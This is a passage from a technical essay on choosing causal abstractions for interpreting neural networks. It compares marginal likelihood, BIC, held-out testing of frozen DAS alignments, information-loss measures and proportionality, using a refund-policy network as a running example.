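$$P(D\mid M)=\int P(D\mid\theta,M)\,\pi(\theta\mid M)\,d\theta$$

The prior π weights each setting before the researcher sees the data. A model whose best setting fits well can still have a low marginal likelihood if most of its settings fit badly.

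Dhir and colleagues use this method to decide whether X causes Y or Y causes X. When both causal models are flexible enough to fit any dataset, researchers can't distinguish them by their best fit, but can sometimes do so by their marginal likelihood. Researchers face a similar problem when non-linear alignments give every candidate model an IIA near 100%.

In the refund example, the settings are the directions of the sites. Suppose all directions are equally likely in advance, and a site works if its direction is within 45 degrees of the right one. In 768 dimensions, a random direction is that close about once in 2³⁸⁸ tries. Specifying two extra sites then takes about 780 bits, and the three-clause model is preferred beyond about 3,000 swaps. If the limit is 10 degrees, specifying them takes nearly 3,900 bits, and the threshold rises to about 15,000 swaps.

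BIC gives the same penalty in both cases because the number of coordinates is the same. The marginal likelihood reflects how precisely the researcher has to set them. Its weakness is that the penalty depends on the prior. A researcher who expected single neurons to represent the clauses would spread the prior over 768 directions instead of the whole space, and the penalty would nearly disappear. The integral would also be difficult to compute for a full DAS alignment.

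### Testing a frozen alignment

Held-out testing removes the need for a penalty on the number of variables. The researcher fits the alignment on one set of swaps, freezes it, and then measures how well each candidate model predicts the results of new swaps. If the extra freedom led DAS to overfit the first set, accuracy will be lower on the second.

Suppose the researcher freezes the three sites and runs 1,000 new single-clause swaps with new products, prices and dates. If the three-clause model still scores 95%, its corrections take 286 bits, compared with 544 for the constant "refuse". The three-clause model is then the better choice, although a researcher using BIC would have rejected it at this sample size. If its accuracy falls to 87%, its corrections take 626 bits because the code is still designed for 95% accuracy, and the constant "refuse" needs fewer bits.

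The methods disagree because BIC adds a penalty for describing the alignment, while held-out testing takes the alignment as given and measures whether it works on new data. AIC is meant to estimate the same kind of predictive accuracy without new data, but its approximation is unreliable when there are more fitted numbers than swaps. I think held-out testing is better for comparing candidate models of a network, since researchers can usually generate more swaps and can learn little about the procedure from the number of coordinates.

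Held-out testing still requires the unfamiliar pairings and control networks from the previous section. It also doesn't favor the simpler of two models that predict equally well. For example, adding a fourth variable to the three-clause model would not change its score if no test replaced that variable's value. A reasonable rule is to choose the smaller model when the paired difference in accuracy on new swaps is close to zero and has a narrow confidence interval.

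### Information loss

Penalties for complexity favour coarse models. Measures of information loss work in the opposite direction, by penalising the detail that a coarse model discards.

Researchers who learn causal abstractions need to measure error because their definition of an abstraction may permit almost any simplification. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* (2026), for example, counts any mapping that reaches every high-level value as an abstraction, even if the low-level and high-level models predict different effects of interventions. A separate error score measures that difference.

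If models are scored only on agreement, a trivial model can score perfectly. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) begins with a measure of agreement called interventional consistency. It compares intervening in the detailed model and then simplifying the result with simplifying first and then intervening in the coarse model. A coarse model with only one possible state contains no information, but its error is zero because both procedures always end in that state.

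One alternative, interventional information loss, translates the coarse model's result back into detailed values and compares it with the detailed model's result. When several detailed values correspond to one coarse value, the translation spreads that value's probability evenly among them.

For the refund policy, suppose we set the details of a request and want to recover the three clause values. If the request fails only clause A, the clause network represents exactly that, but the check variable is set to "not satisfied", which translates back into seven equally likely combinations of clause values. The distance between the two results is 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1. Three clause variables would lose no information, and neither would the check variable if we wanted to recover only the answer. The measure counts lost distinctions among the outcomes the researcher has chosen, not variables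 or parameters, so it is misleading when those outcomes include details nobody needs.

Zennaro and colleagues show that the choice of measure can change which abstraction scores best. They simplify a detailed causal model of smoking and lung cancer into one in which smoking affects a health index. When they minimised the consistency error, the two models gave nearly equal probabilities for the index for non-smokers, 0.607 and 0.600. When they minimised information loss, the probabilities were 0.413 and 0.498.

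The coarse model then replaced part of the detailed one to predict car accidents. The detailed model gave smokers a 0.766 probability of an accident. The abstraction with the lowest information loss gave 0.680, and the one with the lowest consistency error gave 0.341. The latter was better for comparing health scores but much worse as an input to further calculations.

How a measure combines errors also matters. *Targeted Reduction of Causal Models* (Kekić, Schölkopf and Besserve, 2023) averages the error over interventions, while some earlier work takes the worst case. Under the escalation policy, for example, the two-valued check variable is wrong on 12.5% of all swaps, but on every swap whose source fails only on price. The paper's measure lets researchers give more weight to the interventions that matter most, so a shop concerned about escalations could make such sources more common in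 the test.

Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is awkward to use for IIA because it becomes infinite if the network ever produces an answer to which the candidate model gives zero probability. Most candidate models predict a single answer with certainty, so the researcher would have to add an error rate, as in the description-length calculation.

### How specific a cause should be

The choice between coarse and fine models also depends on what the researcher wants to explain. Philosophers discuss this under the name of proportionality, the idea that a cause should be no more specific than its effect requires. Eberhardt, Fang and Zhang (2024), in *Proportionality and the Effect-of-Cause Question*, adopt a precise version. Two values x₁ and x₂ of a cause belong together exactly when setting either one gives the effect E the same probabilities:

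$$x_1\sim x_2 \iff P(E\mid do(x_1))=P(E\mid do(x_2))$$

Merging all such values produces the coarsest cause variable with definite effects, and there is only one.

If the effect is the shop's answer, this rule merges the seven failing combinations and selects the check variable. A more specific cause could mislead. If an item was late, opened and too expensive, saying the shop refused the refund because it was late wrongly suggests that an earlier return would have succeeded.

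An auditor who wants to know whether the network applies each clause asks, for each request, what the network would answer if one clause had been different. The failing combinations then no longer belong in one group, because a request that fails only clause A would become acceptable if A were true, while one that fails only clause B would not. Changes to one clause at a time divide the eight combinations into five groups: no failures, a failure of A only, of B only, of C only, and two or more failures. If the auditor may also change two clauses at once, all eight combinations differ, so the same rule that selected the check variable now requires the clause values.

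Eberhardt and colleagues also reject the stronger claim that an overly specific cause is no cause at all. In Yablo's example, scarlet food still makes the bird peck, even though "red" is the better explanation. So a statement about clause A can be true even when the check variable better explains an ordinary refusal. To test that statement, the auditor has to hold the other clauses fixed, because the effect of making A true depends on them.

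A check variable could also hide a clause that the network never applies. When the date and packaging clauses always agree, as in the earlier example, the check variable can pass every swap even if the network ignores the packaging. The three-clause model can reveal the missing packaging check with the same requests. The auditor copies the packaging site from a late, opened item into a request that satisfies the whole policy. The three-clause model predicts a refusal, but if the date neuron is the site for clause A, no other site can make the network refuse because of the packaging.
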